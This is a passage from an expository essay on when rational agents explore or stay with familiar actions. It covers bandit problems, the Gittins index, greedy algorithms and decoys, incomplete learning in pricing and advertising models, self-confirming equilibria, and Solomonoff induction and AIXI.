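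Aversion to risk can have the same effect. Lara Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that the gains from good evidence do not always make up for the risk of misleading evidence. In Buchak's theory, an agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of each improvement on them. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply this rule to a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent can take $1,000 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The gamble has a 99% chance of paying at least $1,000 and a 10% chance of paying a second $1,000, so the agent values it at

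$$0.99^2\times 1000+0.10^2\times 1000\approx 990$$

It therefore takes the certain $1,000. If it learned that its ticket was one of the first eleven, it would value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and would switch. With any other ticket, both options pay $1,000. So learning whether the ticket is one of the first eleven leads to the same payoffs as taking the gamble, which the agent now values at $10 less than the certain payment.

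Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether this shows that avoiding evidence can be reasonable or that this kind of risk aversion is unreasonable. Either way, none of these exceptions supports skipping an easy test just because a familiar action has worked for a long time.

### What a trial costs

An agent who tries something new usually gives up a familiar reward. Suppose a safe action yields 1/2 in every period. An untried action yields either 1 in every period, with probability p, or 0 in every period, and one trial reveals which. The agent's discount factor is d.

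Taking the safe action forever is worth 1/2 + d/2 + d²/2 and so on, which adds up to 1/(2(1 − d)). If the agent tries the new action and it works, the agent keeps using it and gets a total of 1/(1 − d). If it fails, the agent gets nothing this period and goes back to the safe action, for a total of d/(2(1 − d)). The trial is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-d}+(1-p)\frac{d}{2(1-d)}>\frac{1}{2(1-d)},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

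| Discount factor d | Try the new action if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

A failed trial loses the agent half a unit once, while a success brings an extra half unit in every period, so a patient agent should try even an action that will probably fail. If p, the probability that the action works, is below the threshold, the agent does better on average by not trying it. It then learns nothing, so p stays the same and the agent never tries the action, even if it would have worked.

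The threshold is higher if failure does harm. With d = 0.99, it rises from about 0.01 to 0.17 if a failed trial loses the agent 10 units, as much as the safe action yields in twenty periods. If a failed trial would leave the agent with nothing forever, the agent should try only when p is above 1/2, however patient it is.

### The Gittins index

The same calculation can put a price on the untried action. Suppose the safe action pays s instead of 1/2. The agent is indifferent between the safe action and a trial when

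$$s=\frac{p}{1-d+pd}$$

With p = 0.1, this is 0.10 for an agent with d = 0, about 0.53 for d = 0.9 and about 0.92 for d = 0.99. So the most patient agent should give up a certain 0.9 per period to try an action with a one-in-ten chance of yielding 1. The untried action's expected reward in the first period is only 0.1, and the rest of the 0.92 comes from what the agent can do if the trial succeeds.

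In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins extended this idea to actions whose rewards are noisy, so that one trial doesn't settle the matter. The *Gittins index* of an action is the certain payment per period that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and using the action for a while, with the option of switching to the payment at any time. If rₜ is the action's reward in period t, the index is

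$$G=\max_{\tau}\frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}d^{\,t}r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}d^{\,t}\right]}$$

Here E is an average over the agent's uncertainty, and τ is a rule for when to stop, such as "stop after the first failure". The rule must allow at least one trial. The formula divides the expected discounted reward before stopping by the expected discounted number of periods before stopping.

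Gittins proved that an agent choosing among several such actions maximises its expected discounted reward by always taking the one with the highest index. The agent can calculate each index separately, without considering every possible sequence of trials. It therefore loses nothing by leaving an action untried as long as another action has a higher index.

This result holds only if the agent takes one action at a time, an action's prospects don't change while the agent isn't using it, and the results of one action carry no information about another. The last condition fails for two wells that share groundwater. In such cases, an agent may learn enough about an untried action by using a familiar one.

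### When a greedy agent learns enough anyway

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. A *greedy* agent always takes the action that currently looks best and never deliberately explores, like an agent with d = 0. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. A greedy agent's regret grows in proportion to time if it gets stuck on an inferior action, and much more slowly if it finds the best one.

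*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) begins with a well-known failure of the greedy agent, which always chooses the action with the highest average reward so far. In the example, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, another gives 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and the agent has tried each once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better action gave 0 and the worse one gave 1. The agent then never returns to the better action, because that action's average stays at 0 while the other's can never fall to 0. From then on, it gets 0.2 less per period on average than the better action would give.

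A greedy strategy succeeds if the average rewards of its two options add up to a known number. Suppose a player bets on heads or tails of a bent coin and wins 1 for each correct guess. The chances of winning on heads and on tails must add up to 1. If the player keeps betting on heads and wins only 40% of the time, tails must win 60%, so the player learns to switch without ever having bet on tails.

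To find out which problems are like the coin, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the agent has a finite list of possible descriptions of the world, one of which is true. Each description gives every action an average reward. The greedy agent finds the description that best fits its results so far and takes the action that is best according to that description. For example, a baker might consider three descriptions of how profit depends on price:

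| Description | Daily profit at the low price | Daily profit at the high price |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 50 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 30 |

If the baker charges the high price once and has a bad day, B may fit better than A. The baker then charges the low price and makes 50 a day on average, exactly as B predicts. A predicts the same, so no number of days at the low price will correct the mistake. Slivkins and colleagues call B a *decoy*. Under a decoy, the best action is one that is really inferior, and the decoy is right about that action's reward. If f* is the true description and a* the truly best action, a decoy f_dec with best action a_dec satisfies

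$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*)$$

Without B on the list, an average of 50 at the low price would fit only A, and the baker would raise the price. A problem is *self-identifiable* if, for every inferior action, knowing its exact average reward is enough to show that it is inferior.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If an inferior action's average reward does not show that it is inferior, some description on the list must give it that same average and make it the best action. That description is a decoy. Conversely, if there is a decoy, even the exact average reward of the decoy's best action can't show that the action is inferior, because the decoy remains possible.

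### Why decoys decide the matter

Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy succeeds in every self-identifiable problem. If the agent keeps taking an inferior action, its observed average reward for that action approaches the true average. Let Γ be the smallest non-zero difference between an action's true average reward and the average that another description gives it. Once the observed average is within Γ/2 of the true one, only the true value fits. Every description with that value makes the action inferior, so the agent stops taking it. Because the agent fits all its data at once, the full proof must also show that results from other actions cannot keep a wrong description as the best fit for long. This holds because each further use of the inferior action adds evidence against every description that is wrong about it.

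With K actions and T₀ periods of initial data, the expected regret after t periods is at most

$$T_0+\left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t)$$

O(log t) means at most a constant times the logarithm of t, which grows very slowly.

If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one result from each action, greedy gets stuck forever with some positive probability. This happens if the first results from the other actions land close to the decoy's predictions, and the running average for the decoy's best action always stays close to its true value. These events concern different actions, so they are independent, and both can happen. The probability of getting stuck is at least

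$$e^{-O(K/\Gamma_{\text{dec}}^2)}$$

where Γ_dec is the same gap measured from the decoy instead of the truth. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time.

These bounds establish what happens in the very long run but may be of little use over a human lifetime. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1, and the unknown constants taken as 1, the first bound multiplies log t by 10,000, while the second guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is at least e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The real probability may be far higher. In the two-action example, it was 15%. Slivkins and colleagues note that stronger guarantees exist for only a few kinds of problem.

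When the greedy algorithm succeeds, the structure of the problem is mostly responsible. In a self-identifiable problem, regret grows more slowly than time for any method that stops taking an action once the data have shown it to be inferior. An agent can safely skip exploration in these problems because taking an inferior action in the ordinary course of events eventually shows that it is inferior.

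### How common are decoys?

Slivkins and colleagues looked for decoys in several standard kinds of bandit problem and found them in almost all cases. In one kind, the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. Its current action might then be the best one, because rewards could fall as actions become less similar to it.

The baker may get stuck at the wrong price even when the shape of the profit curve is known. Suppose the baker sets a price a between 0 and 1 and knows that profit has the form c − (a − μ)², but not the best price μ or the highest profit c. If the best price is really 0.6 and gives a profit of 0.8, a price of 0.2 gives 0.64. A curve that peaks at 0.2 with a height of 0.64 also fits that result, so it is a decoy. The baker could get stuck at any other price in the same way. Because the shape is known, learning the average profit at one other price would be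 enough to find the peak.

Decoys are also common when the effects of several choices simply add up. Suppose a machine has two switches. The first adds 0.5 to the output when it is up and subtracts 0.5 when it is down, and the second does the same with 0.1. The highest output is 0.6, with both switches up. An operator who thinks the effects are 0.3 and −0.1 will put the first switch up and the second down, expecting 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The actual output is also 0.4, because 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The operator cannot separate the two effects as long as the switches stay where they are.

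A greedy agent can do well without any such structure if a large number of actions are nearly as good as the best one. If it gives up on one of them after bad luck, it can find another almost as good.

### Varied circumstances can do the exploring

An agent that never sets out to experiment may still vary its actions because its circumstances vary. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks best for each patient will give different treatments to different patients, and may learn over time how each treatment works for each kind of patient. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives conditions under which this variation makes deliberate experiments unnecessary.

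They represent each patient by a list of measurements, X, and assume that a treatment's average result is a weighted sum of these measurements, with different unknown weights for each treatment. Their main condition, *covariate diversity*, is that there is some λ₀ > 0 such that, for every list of weights u,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(E\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0$$

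The bold 1 is an indicator that selects the patients whose measurements, weighted by u, add up to at least zero. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is positive only if these patients' measurements differ enough for the doctor to estimate every weight. So each group must be varied enough for the doctor to learn about all the measurements, however the doctor's current opinions divide patients between two treatments. The doctor also knows every measurement behind each choice, so hidden confounders cannot distort the comparison as they did in the Facebook studies.

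Under this condition, Bastani and colleagues prove that a greedy agent's regret with two treatments grows as slowly as any method can achieve. But the condition holds only if each treatment looks best for some patients, whatever the doctor currently believes. It fails if one treatment could look worse for everybody, because the doctor would then stop using that treatment. The doctor can also stop using a treatment when there are three or more, and the greedy agent is then certain to succeed only in special cases.

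In a comparison by Bietti and colleagues, cited by Bastani and colleagues, greedy beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400 of 524 public datasets from medicine, language, sensors and other fields. This shows that greedy is often a good choice when each case differs from the last, but Slivkins and colleagues describe the evidence from large experiments as mixed. An agent also may not know in advance whether its cases are varied enough for greedy to work. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and begins to explore only if its estimates are improving more slowly than they should.

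Slivkins and colleagues find that varied cases are enough only if a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, connects them. If the agent knows only that similar cases have similar results, almost every problem has decoys, however much the cases vary. With a weighted sum, even small random differences between cases can be enough, as long as they affect every weight the agent needs to learn.

A new action may depend on a weight that no familiar action involves. Suppose a hospital correctly understands its existing drugs but wrongly believes that a new drug's active ingredient is harmful. It will give every patient one of the existing drugs, and all its predictions about those drugs will be right. However varied the patients are, their results won't reveal the mistake, because none of them takes the new ingredient.

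## Can a rational learner stay wrong forever?

Unlike the greedy hospital, a hospital that planned ahead would weigh what it could learn from a trial of the new drug against the harm the trial might do. But an agent can reason perfectly, experiment exactly as much as is worthwhile, and still settle permanently on the wrong action. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) modeled pricing as a bandit problem in which the seller doesn't know how customers respond to prices. A seller who experiments optimally may still settle on the worse price.

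Suppose a shop earns 1/2 from each customer at its low price. At the high price it earns 1 from each customer who buys and nothing from the rest. The owner thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of customers would buy at the high price. Each sale at that price multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each refusal divides them by four. The best plan is to start with the high price and abandon it once refusals outnumber sales by a margin that depends on the discount factor d. The owner then charges the low price forever, because the owner learns nothing about demand at the high price from sales at the low one.

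If 80% of customers would in fact buy, the high price earns 0.8 on average, and abandoning it is a mistake. An unlucky run of early refusals can still lead to it:

| Discount factor d | Margin of refusals at which the owner gives up | Chance of abandoning the high price when it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |

An owner with d = 0.9 who gives up still thinks there is a 1 in 17 chance that the high price was better. This estimate is correct, since 1 in 17 of the owners who give up at this point is making a mistake. None of them has misread the evidence, and another trial would, on average, cost each of them more than it is worth. More patient owners make this mistake less often, but no discount factor below 1 rules it out.

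### When waiting always looks better than testing

The shop owner goes wrong only through bad luck. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) construct a case in which an agent has no bad luck but still never tries the better of two actions, however patient it is.

The agent chooses between actions A and B, each of which can pay 0, 1/2 or 1. In fact A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. The agent starts out 90% sure of a pessimistic hypothesis, that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0. It spreads the other 10% evenly over all the possible probabilities of the three payments under each action, treating the two actions as unrelated. Every range of possibilities around the truth, however small, gets some probability, so the agent has not ruled the truth out.

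The agent tries A and receives 1/2. The pessimistic hypothesis predicted this with certainty, while under most of the alternatives A's payments vary. If s is A's chance of paying 1/2, spreading the 10% evenly gives s a density of 2(1 − s), so the alternatives together predict n payments of 1/2 in a row with probability

$$\int_0^1 s^n\,2(1-s)\,ds=\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the pessimistic hypothesis are then

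$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\times\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}}=\frac{9(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

to 1. They start at 9 to 1, and reach 594 to 1 after ten payments and about 46,000 to 1 after a hundred. In the example of the two wells, clear water from the near well left the odds on the far well unchanged. Here each payment from A makes the agent more certain of something false about B, because its prior links a steady A to a worthless B.

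A very patient agent never tries B, even though growing confidence alone would not stop it from trying B once. It always has a better plan. Whenever it is about to try B, it could instead keep using A until A yields something other than 1/2, which would prove the pessimistic hypothesis false, and then try B as planned.

At the start, the pessimistic hypothesis has a probability of 0.9. If it is true, trying B now loses 1/2 and waiting avoids that loss, so waiting saves at least 0.45 on average. If it is false, which has a probability of 0.1, waiting only delays the plan. When A pays something other than 1/2 with probability r in each period, the delay lasts 1/r periods on average, which comes to two periods when averaged over all the alternatives. Each period of delay loses at most 1, so waiting loses at most 0.2 on average. After n payments of 1/2, the saving and the loss become 0.45 and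 0.2/(n + 1), both scaled up by the same factor, so the argument for waiting gets stronger as n grows.

In the trial-threshold calculation, a more patient agent had more reason to try the action because the alternative was never to try it. This agent is choosing between testing B now and testing it at a time it expects to come soon, so what it gains and what it loses by waiting are both small one-off amounts, and a higher discount factor doesn't change its choice. But A always yields 1/2, so the signal the agent is waiting for never comes, and the agent loses 1/2 in every period forever.

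The agent also sticks with A for a long time if A almost always pays 1/2. If A pays something else once in a thousand periods, the agent waits a thousand periods on average before trying B. With d = 0.99, it loses at least 91% as much by waiting as it would by never trying B. A much more patient agent would do well here, but it would do badly if A's unusual payments were rarer.

The agent needs a prior that puts a large probability on one exact hypothesis about both actions. The prior doesn't have to be dogmatic, since the agent expects nothing worse from B than one period without pay. Fudenberg and He point out that if the agent thought A and B were unrelated, it would learn nothing about B from A's payments and would have nothing to wait for.

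### Why an advertiser's budgets bunch together

Firms rarely choose between just two actions. An advertiser, for example, can spend any amount and adjust its budget as it learns. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove that constant small adjustments do not in general lead to the truth, even though any two different budgets, each repeated often enough, would reveal how sales respond to spending.

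In their model, the agent chooses x in each period and sees

$$y=\alpha+\beta x+\varepsilon$$

For the advertiser, x is the change in its campaign from a neutral level, y is sales, α is baseline sales, β is the return to advertising, and ε is random noise with variance 1. The firm knows that sales follow this formula but doesn't know α or β. It starts with a normal (bell-shaped) prior over both and updates by Bayes' rule. Its profit is y − x²/2, so the best choice is x = β, and a firm that ignores the future sets x equal to b, its current estimate of β.

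Suppose α and β are both 1, but the firm believes that the baseline is 1.25 and the return is 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Actual sales also average 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so nothing surprises the firm. It earns 1.375 per period, although x = 1 would earn 1.5. This is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. The agent's action is optimal given its belief, and its belief fits the results of that action at least as well as any other hypothesis it considers. The definition allows for agents who have never considered the true hypothesis, but this firm has considered it, and its false belief fits sales at x = 0.5 just as well.

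Many such equilibria exist, because for every b within the allowed range of actions, some wrong baseline makes the predictions correct. A firm that stayed exactly at one of them would learn nothing more about β. But random noise keeps changing the firm's estimate, and therefore its spending, and each change produces evidence about the true slope. Whether the firm escapes depends on how much evidence these changes produce in total.

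Let V be the firm's precision about β, defined as 1 divided by the variance of its belief. Let D be the gap between the firm's next action and the average of its past actions. After many periods, and when the firm's estimates are close to the truth, roughly

$$V_{t+1}\approx V_t+D_t^2,\qquad D_{t+1}\approx\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\right)D_t$$

According to the first formula, the firm learns about the slope only from unusual actions. If it spends its usual amount and sees a surprising sales figure, it can't tell whether advertising works better than it thought or the baseline is higher, and under Bayes' rule it revises the baseline. The second formula holds because a surprise moves the estimate of β in proportion to the gap, and the estimate sets the next action. When the gap is small, the evidence is weak and the estimate barely changes, so the next gap is small too.

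The multiplier in the second formula averages 1, but repeatedly multiplying a quantity by a varying number that averages 1 tends to shrink it. A gap that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its original size. The firm learns β exactly only if V grows without limit. As V increases, the multiplier gets closer to 1 and the gap shrinks more slowly, but Kaji and colleagues prove that it still closes fast enough to keep V finite.

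The proof requires the agent's choice of action to respond smoothly to its beliefs, even when a change in belief leaves its prediction for the current action the same. A rule that always aims at a fixed level of sales doesn't meet this condition, and an agent following it can have a high chance of learning the truth. The theorem covers most automated bidding and pricing systems that maximise each period's profit.

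### The advertiser who plans ahead

A firm that cares about the future has a reason to vary its spending on purpose. Suppose it has been spending the amount that looks best and now spends e more. Expected profit is nearly flat around its highest point, so this loses only e²/2. The experiment also adds about e² to V. While β is uncertain, the firm expects to lose 1/(2V) per period by spending the wrong amount, and the extra precision reduces that loss by about e²/(2V²) in every later period. Ignoring anything the firm would learn later anyway, the experiment is worthwhile if

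$$\frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{e^2}{2V^2}>\frac{e^2}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad V<\sqrt{\frac{d}{1-d}}$$

Both the cost and the value are *second order*, meaning proportional to the square of e. Making the experiment ten times smaller makes it a hundred times cheaper but also a hundred times less informative, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the firm already knows, not on the experiment's size. Once V passes the threshold, small deliberate experiments cost more than they are worth, and the firm behaves almost like one that ignores the future.

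*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) formalizes this reasoning. It proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1, an advertiser following an optimal policy ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope with probability 1. The same is true of a seller setting a price and a central bank trying to control inflation. The only exceptions are special cases with zero prior probability, such as when the best budget is exactly at the edge of the allowed range. Outside these cases, a policy with any chance of learning the slope exactly is not optimal, so an advertiser who knows the theorem should still follow the optimal policy, even though it is certain in advance that its final estimate will be wrong.

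"Wrong" here means not exactly right, and the theorem puts no minimum on the size of the error. The firm's belief settles into a bell curve that never narrows to a point, so the firm knows that the true slope may be somewhat higher or lower than its estimate.

The error can be large if the firm starts with a confident and mistaken belief. Kaji and colleagues simulated a case where α and β are both 1 and the firm plans ahead with d = 0.6. They ran 256 histories of 1,000 periods from each of several starting beliefs. The median final estimate was 0.53 for firms that started with an estimated return of 0.5, and 1.36 for those that started at 1.5. If these firms set their spending based on their final estimates, they earn about 7% and 4% less than the maximum possible profit, respectively. From a third starting belief, some firms got stuck near a wrong estimate while others were still learning.

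These conditions favour getting stuck. With d = 0.6, the rough threshold for V is about 1.2. The firms that started at 0.5 and 1.5 began with V = 4, so from the first day they had little reason to experiment. The simulation shows that confident mistakes can last among impatient firms, but not how often real firms start that way.

A firm can also go wrong when its initial beliefs are unbiased. In a separate simulation, Kaji and colleagues followed 2,000 advertisers who ignored the future, with α and β both equal to 10. All began with the same prior, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated the baseline and underestimated the return to advertising, and 44% made the opposite mistake. The two groups differed only through chance variation in their sales. Earlier work by Heidhues and colleagues produced similar errors by assuming that people hold an unshakable false belief about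 their own ability. In these simulations, firms make such errors even though they are willing to revise all their beliefs.

### What patience guarantees

Fudenberg and He also prove a positive result. If the agent's prior meets a certain condition, its regret, measured as a discounted average per period, shrinks to nothing as its discount factor approaches 1:

$$R=(1-d)\,E\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}d^{\,t}\,\ell_t\right]$$

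Here ℓₜ is the regret from the action taken in period t. The guarantee is uniform, so a sufficiently patient agent loses little even under the worst-case truth.

To meet the condition, start with a prior that treats all the unknowns as unrelated and rules nothing out, such as the beta distributions for the bags of marbles. The agent may then raise or lower the probability of any combination, but only by factors between two fixed positive numbers. For example, suppose two actions succeed with unknown chances p₁ and p₂. An agent that thinks good actions tend to go together might use the density

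$$1+\tfrac12(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

which always lies between 1/2 and 3/2. However many times this agent uses the first action, its probability for any hypothesis about the second can't move further than a factor of three from what it would be if the actions were unrelated. The agent that was waiting for A to vary has no such limit, since its odds against B rise forever.

Part of the proof compares the optimal policy with a simple one that tries every action m times and then keeps whichever did best. An agent with discount factor d effectively plans over H = 1/(1 − d) periods. The trials lose at most an amount proportional to m, and choosing by averages of m results loses about 1/√m per period afterwards. Suppose m is near H^(2/3), for example 100 when d is 0.999 and H is 1,000. The simple policy's loss per period is then proportional to 1/H^(1/3). Under the agent's own beliefs, the optimal policy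 must do at least as well, so it can't lose more than this on average.

This average could still include large losses under truths that the agent considers unlikely. The condition on the prior rules this out, because it makes it very likely that the agent always keeps some minimum probability on hypotheses near the truth. An agent that chose bad actions too often would then also be doing badly by its own beliefs. Fudenberg and He leave open how far the condition can be relaxed. For instance, they don't know whether the guarantee holds in ordinary bandit problems for every prior that links the actions and spreads its probability smoothly over all possibilities.

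At first sight, a guarantee that losses vanish seems to conflict with a theorem that the advertiser is always wrong. The two results concern different models, since Fudenberg and He assume a finite number of actions and outcomes, while the advertiser can choose any budget in a range. But the advertiser's own problem shows how both things can happen at once. The rough threshold for V gives the point at which a firm stops experimenting, and from that its typical error and average loss:

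| Discount factor d | Precision V at which experiments stop paying | Typical error in the slope | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

In every row the firm ends up with a wrong slope, but a more patient firm is less wrong and loses less. The theorem about false beliefs describes what the agent believes after unlimited time with d fixed, while the guarantee is about what the agent earns as d approaches 1. Kaji and colleagues add that an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future can learn the slope exactly without lowering that average. It can keep experimenting while the total reward it gives up grows more slowly than time.

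A false belief can therefore be nearly harmless to the person who holds it. In another example from Fudenberg and He, correcting a false belief brings no overall benefit. Commuters choose between two roads. The first always delays them by half an hour. The second delays them by an hour with a probability equal to the share of commuters who use it. At first they all expect that probability to be 3/4. If their discount factor is below 1/3, nobody ever tries the second road, although anyone who did would find it clear. If they are very patient, they try it and learn their mistake, and about half of them end up using it. Both roads then delay commuters by half an hour on average, so total travel time is the same as when everyone was mistaken.

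### False beliefs that fit everything people see

The commuters who all avoid a clear road are in a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each person does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything they then see, but may be false about what would happen if they acted differently. In a *Nash equilibrium*, by contrast, each person's action is best given what the others actually do, so nobody could gain by changing only their own action.

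Patient learners correct some of these false beliefs but not others. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) uses an example from the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon. Under the second law, a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

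A much simpler rule would be to teach everyone that lightning strikes criminals. If people believed it, it would deter crime just as well, without witnesses or judges. But patient young people have many years to profit from crime if the belief is false, so they have reason to test it by committing a few crimes. They would find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and people would stop believing it.

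With the river, young people who commit crimes to test the law learn that crime leads to punishment, because accusers name them and many of them drown. The false belief is about what would happen to someone who accused an innocent person. Only an accuser can test that, and only after a crime. When crime is rare, an accuser who learned something from a false accusation couldn't use it until the next crime, perhaps many years later.

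*Superstition and Rational Learning* models this as a game between a suspect and an accuser. Suppose the river drowns half of the people who enter it, guilty or not, that drowning or execution reduces a person's payoff by 10, and that a false accusation gives the accuser a benefit of 1. An accuser who names the guilty person is executed half the time, for an expected payoff of −5. An accuser who believes that the innocent always survive expects 1 − 10 = −9 from a false accusation. The true expected payoff is 1 − 5 = −4, so lying would be the better choice. To learn this, the accuser would have to accept an apparent loss of 4 today for a possible gain of 1 at each later opportunity, and those opportunities are very rare.

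Fudenberg and Levine prove that the belief about the river can survive among patient, rational people, while the belief about lightning cannot. In their terms, the belief about lightning is one step away from what people normally do, since anyone can test it by committing a crime. The belief about the river is two steps away, because someone must commit a crime and someone else must then lie about it. An accuser who rarely acts also loses almost nothing per period by being wrong. This counts only the learner's own loss, and an innocent person thrown into the river would lose much more.

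The game is deliberately simple, and a few changes could break the equilibrium. If the criminal could also be the accuser, he would have many chances to lie. People might also make false accusations out of malice or by mistake, and others would gradually learn that the innocent drown too. Fudenberg and Levine accept that such accidents happen, and claim only that beliefs two steps away from normal behaviour last longer than those one step away.

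Sometimes several people could run the test, but each leaves it to another. In a game devised by Fudenberg and He, two players each choose between a safe payoff of 2/5 and a risk whose payoff depends on a third player's choice. The average payoffs from the two risks add up to 1, so at least one of the players would gain on average by taking theirs. If either player takes their risk, both see what the third player does. Their priors break Fudenberg and He's condition, so an unrelated move they see in every round makes each more pessimistic about their own risk. Each therefore prefers to wait for the other, however patient they are. After n rounds without either taking a risk, each expects to wait another n + 2 rounds for the other to act.

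## What does a preference for simple hypotheses say about actions never taken?

The agent that waits for A to vary and the players who wait for each other go wrong because of the connections their priors assume. A different prior would have prevented these mistakes, so a prior that is sensible for every problem would help. The best-developed candidate is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. People do something similar when they prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts.

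Computer scientists treat a program that prints a string of symbols as a description of that string. The string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a particular computer print it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. The computer must be *universal*, which means it can run programs written for any other computer once it has a suitable translator.

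Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a prior in the 1960s. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) explains the idea by imagining a computer that receives random bits as its program. Any particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

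Here U is the universal computer and |p| is the length of program p. Researchers call M a *universal prior* because it gives some probability to every pattern a program can produce.

### Why simplicity works for prediction

Suppose a predictor watches a sequence of 0s and 1s that comes from some program of K bits. Before each bit, it adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the sequence so far, and predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it. Every mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight, because the heavier side was wrong. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The true program always survives and has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so

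$$2^{-K}\le 2^{-m},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m\le K$$

A sequence with a 1,000-bit program can therefore cause at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it goes on forever. If the predictor uses a different universal computer, and the translator between the two takes 300 bits, the limit rises to 1,300. The choice of computer adds a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

The choice of computer can still change the probabilities of particular strings enormously. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives the example of a million coin tosses written as a string s. With an ordinary computer, the prior probability of s is about 2 to the power of minus one million. A rigged computer could print s when its program is a single 0, and when the program starts with a 1, ignore the 1 and run the rest as an ordinary program. This computer is still universal, but with it the prior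 probability of s is more than one half.

A predictor that uses the rigged computer initially predicts s, but the first bit that differs from s eliminates the favoured program. Every ordinary program needs only one more bit on that computer, so the limit on mistakes rises by one.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) discusses the objection that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. One response is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. This is reassuring for a passive predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but less so for an agent, which sees only the result of the action it chose.

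### From prediction to action

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents that act, and called the result AIXI. A hypothesis is now an *environment*, a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI weights each environment ν by its simplicity and combines them all into a mixture, ξ:

$$\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu,\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

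AIXI updates the weights in this mixture by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under it. A policy's *value* is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 so it can be read as an average reward per period.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the weights exactly, so researchers study it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to bring enough reward later, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently sure of its environment. It has no separate rule for exploring. AIXI applies the reasoning of the shop owner with an optimal pricing plan to every environment that a program can describe.

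Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that an active agent's losses cannot be limited in the way a predictor's mistakes can. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later period and the other to a reward of 0, with no way back. Whichever door the agent would choose, there is a simple environment in which that door is the bad one. A single wrong choice then loses the agent all later reward, whereas a predictor that gets one bit wrong can still get the next one right.

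### What AIXI learns about its own actions

AIXI does learn to predict the results of what it actually does. If π is AIXI's policy, h is its history so far and μ is the true environment, then with probability 1, as time goes on,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\to 0$$

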